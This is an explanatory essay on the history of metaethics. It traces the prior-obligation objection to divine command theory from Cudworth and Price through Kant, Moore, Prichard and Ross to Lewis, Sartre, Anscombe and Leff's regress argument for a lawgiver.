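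A critic could rely on the conditional alone, a version of the argument that Schroeder attributes to the logician Arthur Prior, who discussed Cudworth in 1949. It would work against someone who claimed that God's will creates even the conditional truths about duty, since God's willing the conditional would have no effect unless it were already true. Schroeder replies that no actual voluntarist is plausibly read as making that claim, though Descartes may be an exception. In the passages that Cudworth quotes, Descartes writes that every law and every reason of truth and goodness depends on God, which seems to include the conditional. When an objector pressed him about arithmetic, he admitted that human beings cannot understand how this could be so. More modest voluntarists can avoid the problem by not claiming that God's will creates the conditional.

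### Rachel's assignment

Schroeder noticed that philosophers who find the objection compelling often still do after hearing about the ambiguity. He thinks this is because a conditional of this sort seems to need a further fact to make it true. For example, if someone can drive from Philadelphia to Destruction Bay, then she can drive from Philadelphia to Anchorage. That conditional is true because there is a road from Destruction Bay to Anchorage. Perhaps the conditional about God's commands also needs a categorical fact to make it true, and the standing duty to obey God is the obvious candidate.

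Some moral explanations clearly work like this. Rachel's poetry professor has told the class to spend an hour every morning writing about whatever they are thinking about. On Monday Rachel is thinking about her feather pillows, so she ought to write about them. On Thursday she is thinking about Phil's smile, so she ought to write about that. The conditional "if Rachel is thinking about something, she ought to write about it" covers both days, and it is true because she has a standing duty to do the assignment.

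Schroeder calls this pattern the Standard Model. An explanation of the form "X ought to do A because P" follows it when three conditions hold:

1. There is some further act B that X ought to do.
2. P is not the only reason why X ought to do B.
3. P explains why doing A is a way of doing B.

In Rachel's case on Thursday, A is writing about Phil's smile, P is the fact that she is thinking about it, and B is writing about whatever she is thinking about. She would have to do B even if she had not thought of Phil.

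The objection works without relying on the ambiguity if we assume that *every* explanation of a duty has to follow the Standard Model. When the voluntarist says that a woman ought to love her neighbour because God commanded it, he then needs a further act that she ought to do, such as obeying God. His theory implies that she ought to obey God because God commanded that too, and this explanation also needs a further act. The only one available is obeying God, so he has to use the duty to obey God to explain that same duty.

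Cudworth and Price had more or less stated the assumption in their accounts of promising. It implies, surprisingly, that any explicable difference between people's duties must come from something that they all ought to do. Many people find it easier to understand why John, who likes skiing, ought to ski than why everyone, whatever they are like, ought to give money to relieve hunger. They may doubt that there are any universal duties. On the Standard Model, that doubt is incoherent, because John could have an explicable reason to ski that others lack only if there were something that everybody ought to do.

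### Why the objection would refute consequentialism too

Nothing in the argument is specific to God. A consequentialist, for example, may hold that whenever someone ought to do something, that is because it would bring about the most good. Most facts about an act do not make it a duty. Schroeder's example is the fact that the agent is exactly thirty miles south of a piece of paper that describes the act in Sanskrit. So the fact that an act would do the most good must have an authority that most facts lack, and this authority seems to consist in the fact that people ought to do whatever would bring about the most good.

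Doing the most good itself looks like a duty, and consequentialism was supposed to explain all duties. The consequentialist would have to say that people ought to do the most good because doing so would do the most good. If people had no such duty already, this would give them no reason to do the most good. The same argument applies to any theory that offers a single explanation for all duties, including theories that derive every duty from self-interest, from a hypothetical contract, or from rules that nobody could reasonably reject.

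A consequentialist can avoid this argument by treating "do the most good" as a basic duty that nothing explains, and Schroeder notes that some do. The theory then explains every duty except that one, just as Barbeyrac's explains every duty except the duty to obey God. So anyone who accepts a basic duty to do the most good but rejects a basic duty to obey God needs a reason other than the lack of an explanation, since both duties lack one.

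Price would have been happy with the general result, because he believed in several basic duties and did not expect one explanation for them all. Most moral philosophers would be less pleased. Many who think the objection refutes voluntarism are much less worried that it threatens consequentialism, although the steps are the same in both cases. Schroeder takes this as evidence that they tacitly allow another kind of explanation.

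### Milwaukee and Chicago

Marcus is north of Chicago because he is in Milwaukee. This explanation also has a background conditional, that if Marcus is in Milwaukee, he is north of Chicago. If the explanation followed the Standard Model, the conditional would depend on Marcus already being north of some other place. But the conditional would still be true if Marcus were at the South Pole, where he would not be north of anywhere.

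Two other facts explain the conditional. Milwaukee is north of Chicago, and for a person to be north of a place is just to be somewhere north of it. Schroeder uses the name "Constitutive Model" for explanations that end in a statement of what something is.

A voluntarist can say the same about duty. On the metaethical reading of "morality depends on God's commands", to have a duty to do something just is to be commanded by God to do it. This explains the conditional without appealing to an earlier duty to obey. Many duties can still follow the Standard Model. A soldier may have a duty to clean his rifle because he has a duty to obey his sergeant, and he may have a duty to obey his sergeant because God has commanded people to obey lawful authority. But when someone asks why God's command makes obeying lawful authority a duty, the voluntarist answers that having a duty just is being commanded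 by God.

A command can create a duty without first having authority of its own, just as a person can be north of Chicago without first being north of somewhere else.

Schroeder suspects that many voluntarists think there is more to duty than God's having commanded something, because when asked why people should obey God, they tend to answer that God created, saved or loves them. They could say instead that to have a duty is to be under a command from one's creator and saviour. Barbeyrac could have used this version, on which being our creator is part of what makes someone's commands duties, so no prior duty of gratitude is needed.

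### The choice that remains

Cudworth and Price had partly foreseen this answer. Cudworth says that his argument applies to good and evil only if they are not "Names for nothing else, but Willed and Commanded". Price's *A Review of the Principal Questions in Morals* (1758) goes further by distinguishing two ways to read theories that base morality on God's will, on positive laws or on self-interest. They may be about what "right" means or about which acts are right. Price thinks they fail as theories of meaning. If "right" meant "commanded", then "it is right to obey a command" would mean only that obeying a command is obeying a command. Yet people can sensibly ask whether it is right to obey.

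This is an early form of the open question argument, which G. E. Moore made famous in 1903. Schroeder concludes that Cudworth and Price needed only the claim that every explanation of a duty follows either the Standard Model or the Constitutive Model, not the stronger claim that every explanation follows the Standard Model. If the voluntarist says that a duty is nothing more than a command of God, he faces the open question argument. If he does not say this, he needs a standing duty to obey God, and the original objection applies.

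So the force of the prior-obligation objection depends on how good the open question argument is, and that argument has a well-known gap, because two expressions can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing. People could sensibly ask whether lightning was an electrical discharge before anyone had shown that it was. Price's argument may show that "right" and "commanded by God" differ in meaning, but a voluntarist can accept this and still hold that being obligatory and being commanded by God are the same property. Robert Adams's voluntarism, from the 1970s, is a constitutive view.

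For the same reason, the prior-obligation objection is not an independent proof that morality cannot be reduced to something else. Any reductive theory can offer a constitutive explanation, and to rule that explanation out, a critic must already have an argument against the reduction. Schroeder uses this point to explain why voluntarism seems more vulnerable than consequentialism. Many people find it more plausible that being obligatory *is* being the act that would do the most good than that it is being what God commands, partly because the first claim explains one moral notion by another, the good.

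This makes voluntarism coherent but does not show that it is true. Someone could say just as coherently that to have a duty is to be under a command from the king. Price's question, why one being's will should oblige and another's not, therefore becomes a question about which account of duty to believe. The voluntarist will probably appeal to God's goodness or love. A condition Väyrynen proposes in *Normative Explanation and Justification* would give him another reason to do so. It requires a complete explanation of why something is wrong or unfair to cite features that at least partly justify certain actions or attitudes. An order alone does not obviously do that, as the example of the man with the slippers shows. A creator's love and goodness might, but then the critic can ask whether they justify obedience only because people already ought to respond to love and goodness by obeying.

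Schroeder leaves it open whether some explanations of duty fit neither model. A voluntarist could also leave the conditional unexplained, holding as a basic moral truth that if God commands something, people ought to do it. This would not reduce duty to anything else or posit a standing duty to obey. Every actual duty would then come from a command, but God would not have made the conditional true by commanding it, so at least one moral truth would not depend on God's commands. The voluntarist would also find it hard to object in principle to someone who treats "if you have promised to do something, you ought to do it" as true without further explanation.

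## 1785 to 1930: Kant's self-given law and the claim that duty needs no proof

A voluntarist who rests God's authority on his goodness has to say what that goodness is. The German philosopher Immanuel Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), argued that both possible answers ruin the theory. Human beings cannot perceive God's perfection directly, so they must form their idea of it from their own concepts, of which morality is the most important. If they use morality to form the idea and then derive morality from the will of a perfect God, they argue in what Kant calls "a crude circle". If they leave morality out, the idea contains only a desire for glory and domination, along with frightening images of power and vengeance, and a moral system built on those would be the opposite of morality.

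The circle is less obvious than Kant suggests. People may learn what God's perfection is through moral concepts even if God's will is what makes acts right, just as they recognised water by its look and taste long before chemists explained both by its composition. But if justice consists in conforming to God's will, the voluntarist cannot also say that God's will has authority because God is just.

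The other half of the dilemma is easier for the voluntarist to answer, because Kant lists only a few of the attributes that remain. Someone can describe God as loving, or as caring how his creatures fare, without saying that love is a duty. Voluntarists since the 1970s have relied on this omission.

Hare (2000), in *Kant on Recognizing our Duties as God's Commands*, thinks Kant was attacking the German philosopher Christian August Crusius rather than voluntarism in general, because Kant said throughout his life that people should recognise their duties as God's commands. Crusius believed that people have a special drive of conscience, separate from their wish to help others, which makes them recognise a divine law and feel bound by it. On Hare's reading, Kant objects that obedience without concern for anyone's good has nothing moral in it.

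Hare may well be right that Crusius provoked the passage. But Kant could consistently have rejected voluntarism as a whole, since someone can believe that God commands every duty but deny that the command makes it a duty. In a later passage that Hare quotes, Kant says that people should regard duties as divine commands, but also as "essential laws of any free will as such" rather than as the arbitrary orders of someone else.

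### Obeying one's own law

Kant thought that earlier moral philosophers, whether or not they appealed to God, had all mistakenly based duty on some object that people want or that others make them want. He calls this heteronomy. It yields only hypothetical imperatives, which apply to people who want the object. "I ought not to lie if I want to keep my good name" does not apply to a man who doesn't care about his good name. A moral imperative is categorical, so he ought not to lie even if lying would bring him no disgrace.

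Kant supports this with a regress of his own. Suppose a man ought to be honest only because he wants God's favour. Then some further law must make him want it, and that law needs another imperative behind it. Kant thinks the series can end only in a law that does not depend on what anyone wants. Setting aside every object of desire leaves him only the form of a law, which is that it holds for everyone. So the supreme law is to act only on a maxim (the rule a person actually follows) that one could also will as a universal law. Kant thinks this amounts to never treating people merely as means. A man who makes a lying promise violates this law because the person he deceives could not agree to what he is doing to her.

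Someone who follows this law obeys only his own will, and Kant calls this autonomy. He pictures all rational beings as members of a "realm of ends", living under common laws that each of them also gives. The realm has a head, who gives the same laws but has no duties, because he has no needs and is subject to nobody else's will.

Barbeyrac had said that nobody can bind himself, because whoever imposes a rule on himself can lift it. Kleingeld and Willaschek (2019) discuss a modern version of this objection in *Autonomy Without Paradox*. According to this version, if a man has a reason to impose the moral law on himself, he is already bound by that reason, which he did not impose, and if he has no reason, his law is arbitrary.

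Kleingeld and Willaschek reply that Kant, despite the usual reading, never clearly claims that people give themselves the supreme law. In their view, he tells people to act *as if* they were giving universal laws through their maxims, and these would be particular laws, such as the one against lying. The principle requiring this is a basic principle of reason that no one laid down. Kain (2005), in *Self-Legislation in Kant's Moral Philosophy*, also denies that Kant regarded the moral law as a human creation, and notes that Kant developed his idea of legislation while arguing against theological voluntarists.

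### Who is the author of the moral law?

In 1797, Kant wrote in *General Introduction to the Metaphysic of Morals* that whoever commands by a law is the author of the obligation to follow it, but not always of the law itself. A law that does have an author is "positive, contingent, and arbitrary", like the deadline for filing tax returns. The moral law is different because our own reason imposes it on us unconditionally. We may also think of it as the will of a supreme lawgiver, as long as we do not think of him as its author. Kant had already said in lectures in the 1770s, which Hare quotes, that not even God could be the author of the laws of morality.

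Kant's position resembles the older view that reason shows what is right and a superior obliges people to do it. But Kant also makes the prior-obligation objection when he says that a lawgiver who binds others by his own choice needs an earlier natural law that gives him the right to do so. God can therefore oblige people to keep the moral law only because reason already gives his will authority.

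Commentators on Kant disagree about whether human beings are authors of the moral law. Hare thinks neither God nor human beings are authors of the law, but both are, in unequal ways, authors of the obligation. Allen Wood, who translated the *Groundwork*, thinks only the rational being who has the obligation can be the law's author, while God can be its legislator, who announces it and attaches sanctions. Neither reading makes the content of morality depend on God's choice.

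Kant has ended the regress only if reason does impose this law on every rational being. Most of the *Groundwork* argues only that *if* duty is real, it rests on autonomy, and Kant admits near the end of the second part that he has not yet shown that duty is real. Korsgaard (2024), in *How We Can Be Free*, finds two attempts to supply the foundation, one in the *Groundwork* and one in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788). In the *Critique*, Kant calls people's awareness of the law a "fact of reason", which they cannot derive from prior knowledge. By 1797 he was comparing moral laws to the postulates of mathematics, which are certain although nobody can demonstrate them.

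If that is Kant's considered view, he ends the regress at a principle that nothing further supports, much as Price did. Korsgaard, developing Kant's view, goes further and tries to derive the law from what it takes to act at all.

### Belief in God as a consequence of duty

Kant thought that morality leads to belief in God, and his argument for this starts from duty:

1. People ought to promote the highest good, a world in which everyone is virtuous and is happy in proportion to their virtue.
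2. Nobody can have a duty to promote something impossible, so the highest good must be possible.
3. Neither the moral law nor the ordinary course of nature connects virtue with happiness. Honest people fall ill and cheats prosper.
4. So anyone who takes the duty seriously must assume that nature has a cause that can bring the two together, and that acts with understanding and will. Such a cause would be God.

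Kant calls God's existence a postulate, something people must assume for the sake of acting morally, rather than theoretical knowledge. Thomas Wizenmann, a contemporary critic, replied that needing something does not make it real. He gave the example of a man who has fallen in love with a beauty he has only imagined and would like to conclude that she exists. Kant agreed about needs that come from our inclinations, but said that the need to assume God exists comes from reason itself. His answer depends on a duty to promote a perfect match between virtue and happiness, and someone might well accept a duty to be honest and kind without accepting that one.

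Even if Kant's moral argument for God succeeds, it does not make God the ground of duty, because God's role in it is to join happiness to virtue. Kant says in *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) that God and immortality are not conditions of the moral law, but only of the object that a will governed by that law must pursue. Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of the will and the highest good* likewise distinguishes being obliged from being able to realise the highest good. Kant had already said in the *Groundwork* that the law keeps its full force for someone who cannot count on nature to favour his happiness. Adding a ruler of the world would give him a strong incentive without giving his conduct any more inner worth.

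Kant says in the *Critique* that if the highest good were impossible, the moral law that commands us to promote it would be false. So if only God could make the highest good possible, there would be no moral law without God. This would not make God the source of the law, because a duty can presuppose something that does not create it. A woman who has promised to drive her friend to the airport could have no duty to take him there if there were no airport, but her duty comes from her promise.

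### Moore's open question

The British philosophers who dominated metaethics in the early twentieth century also held that morality depends on nobody's will, but they did not use Kant's language of lawgiving. The leading figures included the non-naturalists G. E. Moore, H. A. Prichard and W. D. Ross.

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore argues that nobody can define "good". Suppose someone defines it as "what we desire to desire". People can understand the question of whether the things we desire to desire are good and still wonder about the answer. If the definition were right, they couldn't, because the question would only be whether we desire to desire the things we desire to desire. Moore thought any other definition would fail in the same way, and concluded that "good" names a simple property that, like yellow, can't be defined.

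A believer may have no doubt that what God wills is good, and he takes himself to be praising God when he says so. But if "good" meant "willed by God", he would be saying only that God wills what God wills, which is not praise. An atheist who calls kindness good is not claiming that God wills it, and she does not seem to be misusing the word.

Moore also objected to comparing moral laws with the laws of a state. He argued that compelling people to do something does not give them a moral duty to do it. They ought to obey a power only if it is so good that it commands only good things, and those things would be good without the command. He accused Kant of a similar confusion because Kant treated the moral law as an imperative.

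The open question argument has the same gap as Price's version, since it is only about what words mean. It also counts equally against secular definitions. In *Principia*, Moore defined a duty as the act that would produce the most good. Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, answered that nobody means that by "right", and treated Moore's later theory, that good results *make* acts right, as more plausible. So the argument rules out ending the regress with a definition of "good" but does not show where else it ends.

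### Prichard on asking why

Someone who finds a duty burdensome may ask for a proof that he has it. In *Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?*, Prichard (1912) argued that nobody can give one. In *Underivative Duty*, Hurka (2014) thinks Prichard shared most of his important views with other philosophers of the period but often defended them best.

According to Prichard, philosophers had given two kinds of answer. Some tried to show that doing one's duty makes one happy. This answer is irrelevant, because a man convinced that paying his debts will make him happy will want to pay them but will not have learned that he ought to. The promise of heaven would fail for the same reason.

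Others tried to prove a duty from the goodness of the act's results or of the act itself. Paying a debt may do some good, but unless people ought to bring about good, it doesn't follow that the debtor ought to pay. The proof therefore relies on another "ought", which Prichard thinks doesn't match our moral convictions. If the badness of pain were the reason we ought not to hurt others, it would equally be a reason we ought not to hurt ourselves. Yet we call pointless self-injury foolish rather than wrong.

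Prichard held that the goodness of an act itself lies in its motive. If a man pays his bills because he thinks he ought to, the goodness of his act presupposes the duty, so using it to prove the duty would be circular. He might instead pay from a good desire, such as gratitude. But nobody can have a duty to act from a particular desire, and a man who pays only because he fears the county court has still done what he ought to do.

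Prichard concluded that we see our duties directly, though he allowed one kind of "why" question. A woman may ask why she should give a certain man a present, and the answer may be that he once did her a kindness. That answer completes the description of the act, and she can then see that she ought to repay him, just as she can see that a three-sided figure must have three angles.

Prichard compares the demand to prove a duty with the demand to prove that we know that seven times four is twenty-eight. If we had to know that we know this before we could know it, we would also have to know that we know that, and so on forever. He says that someone who begins to doubt a duty should return to the situation, at least in imagination, and consider it again.

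Prichard's survey of possible answers is incomplete. He assumes that an "ought" can come only from another "ought", which is roughly what Schroeder calls the Standard Model. A voluntarist who holds that having a duty just is being under God's command offers neither happiness nor goodness as a proof, and Prichard would need something like Moore's argument to rule this view out. Prichard also answers only one kind of "why". He explains how we can be justified in believing that we ought to repay a kindness, and he says that the kindness makes the repayment right, but he does not explain why it does. Korsgaard later complained that Prichard gives no answer to someone who seriously doubts whether he must do his duty.

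### Ross's list and the axioms of geometry

Prichard foresaw the complaint that his view would leave our duties "an unrelated chaos". Ross brought some order to them without deriving them all from one source. His central notion is the *prima facie* duty, an act with some feature, such as fulfilling a promise, that would make it an actual duty if it had no other morally significant features. Ross apologised for the phrase because it wrongly suggests something that only looks like a duty at first sight.

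Suppose the woman on her way to the airport passes a serious accident. She has a prima facie duty to keep her promise and another to help the victims. Helping is probably her actual duty, but the promise still counts, and she ought to make it up to her friend. Ross compares this with a body on which several forces act. Each force tends to move it in one direction, but its actual movement depends on all of them.

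Ross lists prima facie duties to keep promises, repair wrongs we have done, return services, distribute happiness according to merit, do good to others, improve ourselves and avoid injuring others. He does not claim the list is complete.

Moore thought that a duty always depends on how much good an act will do. Ross supposes that keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good for one person, while breaking it would produce 1,001 for someone else, with no other difference in their effects. He thinks most people would say that the promise should be kept. Defenders of Moore could reply that broken promises weaken general trust, so the effects are never really equal. Ross then imagines two men dying alone together, one of whom has made the other a promise. Nobody else will ever learn whether he keeps it, but he still seems bound by it.

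Ross says the principles on his list are self-evident in the way mathematical axioms are, though nobody is born knowing them. A child sees that two matches and two matches make four, then sees the same with balls on a wire, and eventually grasps that two and two must make four. Similarly, people first see that they ought to keep this or that promise and later grasp that keeping promises is prima facie right as such. Ross thinks these principles belong to the nature of any possible universe with moral agents in it, just as the axioms of geometry and arithmetic belong to its spatial and numerical structure. He says we cannot prove the principles or the axioms, and that neither needs proof. Our judgments about what we ought to do all things considered are much less certain, because no axiom tells us how to weigh one prima facie duty against another.

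The comparison does help against one form of the regress, since a principle can lack further justification without being anyone's arbitrary choice. Nobody decided that two and two make four, and hardly anyone apart from Descartes has thought that arithmetic needs a lawgiver.

Geometry is a weaker example. Euclid's axiom about parallel lines had seemed certain for centuries, but nineteenth-century mathematicians developed consistent geometries without it, and Einstein's theory of gravity, published in 1915, used one of these to describe the physical world. So an axiom can seem self-evident to careful people and still not be true of the space we live in. People also disagree more about morality than about arithmetic. Ross replies that a principle becomes evident only to people who are mature enough and have thought about it enough. That may be so, but it would be circular to treat someone's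 rejection of the principle as proof that he lacks maturity.

Ross also tests moral convictions by comparing them with each other. He calls the convictions of thoughtful people the data of ethics, and says that we should reject one only when it conflicts with others that survive reflection better. That gives the regress of justification a reasonable place to stop, though Ross admits that he cannot prove his principles to someone who does not find them true. The regress of explanation stops at the principles themselves, as brute facts. Moral realists since the 1980s have defended that position in more detail.

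A voluntarist could use the same method and claim that the duty to obey God is self-evident, as Price believed. Ross might reply by treating this duty as he treats the duty to obey a country's laws, which he traces partly to gratitude for the country's benefits, partly to an implied promise made by living there, and partly to the good that the laws do. Barbeyrac's case for obeying God also rested largely on gratitude, which people owe one another too, so on Ross's view obedience to God would not have to be a basic duty.

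## 1943 to 1982: the regress becomes an argument for a lawgiver

For much of the twentieth century, philosophers who wrote about ethics hardly mentioned God. In *The Moral Law and the Law of God* (1969), the English philosopher Peter Geach sets out the short argument that they thought had settled whether morality depends on God. It is close to Socrates' argument against Euthyphro, and it concludes that God's commands do not make anything right, so morality does not need God as its basis.

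Between 1943 and 1982, other writers argued that if we can ask what gives God's commands their authority, we can also ask people who base morality on human choice what gives authority to the values they choose. Some thought that only God could supply an answer, but two of the people who contributed most to the argument, Jean-Paul Sartre and J. L. Mackie, were atheists.

### Lewis on quarrels and instincts

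C. S. Lewis, an Oxford literary scholar, gave a series of BBC talks in 1941 that became the opening of *Mere Christianity* (1952). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the book is almost certainly the twentieth century's best-selling defence of Christian belief.

Lewis starts with the way people quarrel. A passenger who says "That's my seat, I was there first" is expressing annoyance, but he is also appealing to a standard of fairness that he expects the other passenger to know. The other passenger usually answers that he hasn't broken the standard or that he has an excuse. He hardly ever denies that fairness exists.

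Lewis denies that the standard is only an instinct. In his example, a man who hears a cry for help feels an urge to go and an urge to stay out of danger, and he also thinks he ought to follow the first, even if the second is stronger. Lewis argues that whatever judges between two instincts cannot be either of them, just as the sheet music that shows a pianist which note to play is not one of the notes.

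In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), Lewis turns this into a regress. If people ought to obey their instincts because they have a higher instinct to do so, they need a still higher instinct to obey that one, and so on without end. Facts about consequences do not help either, because "this will preserve society" leads to "do this" only if society ought to be preserved. He concludes that some principles must be obligatory for their own sake, or nothing is obligatory at all.

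Prichard and Ross had stopped in much the same place, and Lewis says in the book that he is not arguing for God. He took that further step in the radio talks, where he argued that something directs the universe and makes itself felt as a moral law. He thought it must be more like a mind than like anything else we know, because the only other thing we know is matter, and we can hardly imagine matter giving instructions.

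This leaves out the possibility, which Lewis himself had defended in 1943, that some principles are obligatory for their own sake. Such a principle is neither a mind nor a piece of matter, and it does not need anyone to issue it. In another 1943 essay, "The Poison of Subjectivism", Lewis wrote that God neither obeys the moral law nor creates it.

### Sartre's student

In *Being and Nothingness*, also published in 1943, Sartre wrote that a person's freedom is the only foundation of values, and that nothing justifies adopting one value, or one scale of values, rather than another. A scale of values is a meta-value, so on his view the choice of a meta-value is as unjustified as the choices it was supposed to support.

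Sartre explained the connection with God in a 1945 lecture in Paris, *Existentialism Is a Humanism*. Some French moralists of the 1880s had wanted to give up God but keep honesty and other values exactly as they were. Sartre thought they could not do this because, without God, there is no mind in which such values could exist before human beings choose them. His starting point was Dostoevsky's idea that without God everything would be permitted.

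Sartre's example is a student who asked him for advice during the German occupation of France. The student's brother had died in the fighting of 1940, and the student wanted to avenge him by joining the Free French forces in England. But his mother lived only for him, and his leaving would plunge her into despair. The Christian command to love his neighbour did not specify whether that meant his mother or his fellow soldiers. Kant's rule against treating people merely as means did not settle the matter either, because either choice seemed to risk treating someone that way. Sartre told him that he was free and had to choose.

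The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor objected in 1977 that the example counts against Sartre's theory. The student is torn because his mother and his country both have claims on him that he did not choose. If choosing created such claims, he could end his dilemma by deciding that one of them no longer counted.

A defender of the lawgiver can accept Taylor's point and still say that Sartre was right about values that do rest on choice. But Sartre said that God's existence would change nothing. He recalled the angel who told the biblical Abraham to sacrifice his son. Abraham had to decide for himself that the voice belonged to an angel. That is a difficulty about recognising a command, however, and a command that is hard to recognise could still have authority.

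### Anscombe on "ought" without a law

Elizabeth Anscombe, a Catholic philosopher at Oxford, thought her secular colleagues were using the language of law without believing in a lawgiver. In "Modern Moral Philosophy" (1958), she pointed out that Aristotle wrote at length about justice and courage but had no term for what people now call the "moral" ought. He used "ought" in an ordinary sense, as when we say a machine ought to have oil because it runs badly without it.

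Her explanation is historical. Jews, Stoics and Christians believed that God requires people to be virtuous, so they thought of acting badly as breaking a law. Over many centuries, "ought" came to suggest that a law binds the person. Many people later stopped believing in the divine law but kept the word and the feeling that went with it. Anscombe compares them to people who still speak of criminals after abolishing and forgetting the criminal law and its courts.

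She finds no good replacement for the divine legislator. A society's customs can be terrible, and someone who treats nature as a lawgiver might conclude that the strong should eat the weak. She calls Kant's idea of legislating for oneself absurd, and compares it to calling each of a man's decisions a vote that he always wins by one to nil. Her reason is that a legislator needs superior power over those he binds.

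Anscombe does not infer that God exists. She proposes that people who reject divine law give up the moral "ought", if they psychologically can, and return to the virtues. They should call an act untruthful, unchaste or unjust instead of "morally wrong". They can see that it is unjust to punish a man for something he clearly did not do, without asking whether the punishment also has a property of wrongness. She admits that her proposal has a large gap, because philosophers still need to explain what a virtue is and how it relates to human flourishing.

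Anscombe's history does not by itself prove that duty needs a lawgiver. The word "disaster" comes from the belief that bad stars cause misfortunes, but people who reject astrology can still use the word correctly. Clarke and Price also pose a problem for her, because they believed in God and in strict duties but argued that no command could have created those duties. And if people can talk of justice instead of duty, as she recommends, an unbeliever who gives up moral obligation can still object to cruelty.

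### Leff's "grand sez who"

Arthur Leff, a law professor at Yale, gave the regress its best-known form in a 1979 lecture, which *Comments on Arthur Leff's "Unspeakable Ethics, Unnatural Law"* (Connor 2008) reprints in full. Leff thinks people want two incompatible things: to find authoritative rules for how to live, and to be free to decide for themselves what they ought to be.

Suppose someone says that it is wrong to commit adultery. A listener can answer with what Leff calls "the grand sez who", the retort of barrooms and schoolyards. It has force, he argues, for the following reasons:

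- A moral statement evaluates an action or some other state of the world.
- An evaluation needs an evaluator.
- If there is no God, the only available evaluators are people.

Leff explains why people cannot be the lawgiver by comparing moral statements to performative utterances, which create the facts they state. When a cleric says "I now pronounce you man and wife", the couple become married. But the words work only because rules give the cleric this power, and the same words from an impostor may have no effect. Someone could likewise create a duty by saying "you ought to do this" only if rules gave him the power to settle what people ought to do. The dispute is about who has the power to make those rules.

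He then considers the human candidates. One is whoever people actually obey. This makes every system in force equally valid, so nobody can say that any of them ought to be different. Another is each person as his own lawgiver, which makes everyone a "Godlet". If two Godlets want the same object and one shoulders the other aside, neither has a standard for criticising the result. An agreement between them would not help, because each would be bound by it only if he thought that promises ought to be kept. Clarke had made a similar point against Hobbes.

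Counting votes requires a rule that the majority should win, and no individual voter can supply it. Some philosophers prefer the judgments of people who have thought carefully. Leff imagines one person whose view fits with everything else she believes and another who contradicts himself and does not care. We can prefer the first person's view only if someone has the power to declare consistency better than inconsistency, and Leff asks who has that power and how they got it. A theorist may also declare that happiness or wealth is good without naming an evaluator. Leff replies that a good state of affairs must be good to someone.

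The regress appears most clearly in Leff's account of the United States Constitution. Americans can settle many disputes by treating the Constitution as if it were God. When it does not address a question, judges have to make law instead of finding it. They can say that a fair system must protect minorities or keep the political process open, but they cannot say why one principle is better than the other without a further standard. Leff calls this regress "fatally, not infinite", because it soon ends with people whom nobody has authorised.

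Leff expressly set aside the question of whether God exists and claimed only that nothing else could do what God would do. At the end he says that everything is "up for grabs" but insists that napalming babies is bad and that evil exists, and then adds "Sez who?" Calhoun (2004), in *Grounding Normative Assertions*, reviews Leff's other writings and thinks they strongly suggest that he did not believe in God, though nobody can be certain.

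### From values to meta-values to God

None of these writers states the whole argument. Lewis supplies the belief in objective moral truths, Sartre the claim that nothing justifies a choice of values, and Leff the claim that only God could end the challenge. Put together, it runs:

1. Some moral truths are objective.
2. Every value needs an evaluator, someone whose evaluation gives it its authority. *(Contested.)*
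3. If human beings are the only evaluators, every value rests on a human choice.
4. Choosing one value over another is arbitrary unless a prior value, a meta-value, justifies the choice. *(Contested.)*
5. If people chose the meta-value too, that choice needs a further meta-value, and so on. The series either never ends or stops at an arbitrary choice.
6. Neither outcome gives us an objective moral truth.
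7. So the series ends in something that no human being chose.
8. What ends it must be a person whose evaluations need no further authority. *(Contested.)*
9. No human being is such a person. So there is one who is not human, and this is God.

Premise 6 assumes that an endless series would be a defect, which some philosophers dispute. The argument also depends on its first premise, which Sartre rejected. So did the American judge Richard Posner, whom Leff criticized. According to Calhoun, Posner agrees that only God could support universal moral judgments, but he thinks no such judgments exist. For him, a moral claim states a local fact, like the temperature in Chicago.

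The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that defenders of moral arguments can find unbelievers who accept each half of their case. Secular realists agree that there are objective moral truths, and sceptics such as Nietzsche agree that morality needs God. This is a fair reply to the charge that the argument assumes its conclusion. But the two groups accept different halves, so an unbeliever can accept one and reject the other. William Lane Craig's later version keeps both halves and drops the regress.

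### Values and evaluations

Leff's claim that an evaluation needs an evaluator is true if "evaluation" means the act of judging, just as a measurement needs someone or something to make it. But a mountain has a height whether or not anyone has measured it, and his argument depends on the stronger claim that nothing is good or bad until someone has judged it so. Moore, Prichard and Ross all denied that claim, and Leff gives little reason for it.

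His reply to people who call happiness good depends on a similar ambiguity. "Good to someone" can mean good in someone's opinion or good for someone. Relief from pain is good for a patient even if neither she nor anyone else has judged it. It may still not be a moral value, but that needs a separate argument.

John Stuart Mill had already compared moral principles with principles that need no legislator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that he was thinking of rules of logic, such as the rule that it is wrong to believe both a statement and its denial. Defenders of a lawgiver answer that duties differ from rules of logic, because someone who makes a logical mistake may feel silly but has no reason to feel guilty. That difference may show that duties involve other people in a way that logic does not, but it does not show that every value needs an evaluator.

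Leff cannot easily treat logic as one more human preference. He says the demand for coherence is an assumption nobody can defend. Yet he offers to *prove* that any system of values can rest only on human will, and a listener who rejects coherence can say "sez who?" to the proof.

Leff also says that the death of God did to systems of values what the logician Kurt Gödel did to systems of logic. In 1931, Gödel showed that if a consistent formal system is strong enough for basic arithmetic, and a machine could list its axioms, then there is some arithmetical statement that the system can neither prove nor disprove. Some of these statements are still true. So the comparison supports Leff's claim that we cannot prove our basic values, but not his further suggestion that there may be nothing for us to find.

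Believers in natural law reject the choice between God's bare command and human will. The Underground Thomist, a website that defends the natural law tradition, says lawyers who share Leff's problem find that tradition incomprehensible because they have taken nature to be chaotic and meaningless. Leff had considered natural law without a lawgiver in a 1976 article. According to Calhoun, he thought its defenders must either treat whatever exists as right or give some part of nature a special authority, which would reintroduce God under another name. But this argument again assumes that only an evaluator can have authority.

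### Stopping without a further value

The step from values to meta-values assumes that people need a prior value to reasonably hold any value. Some religious thinkers reject this, including the Israeli rabbi Michael Abraham. In *Second-Order Value* (2024), he answers a reader who suggests that a supreme value must oblige people to follow their other values. Abraham replies that a supreme value would then need another value to support it, and so on without end. He thinks values bind people simply because they are values.

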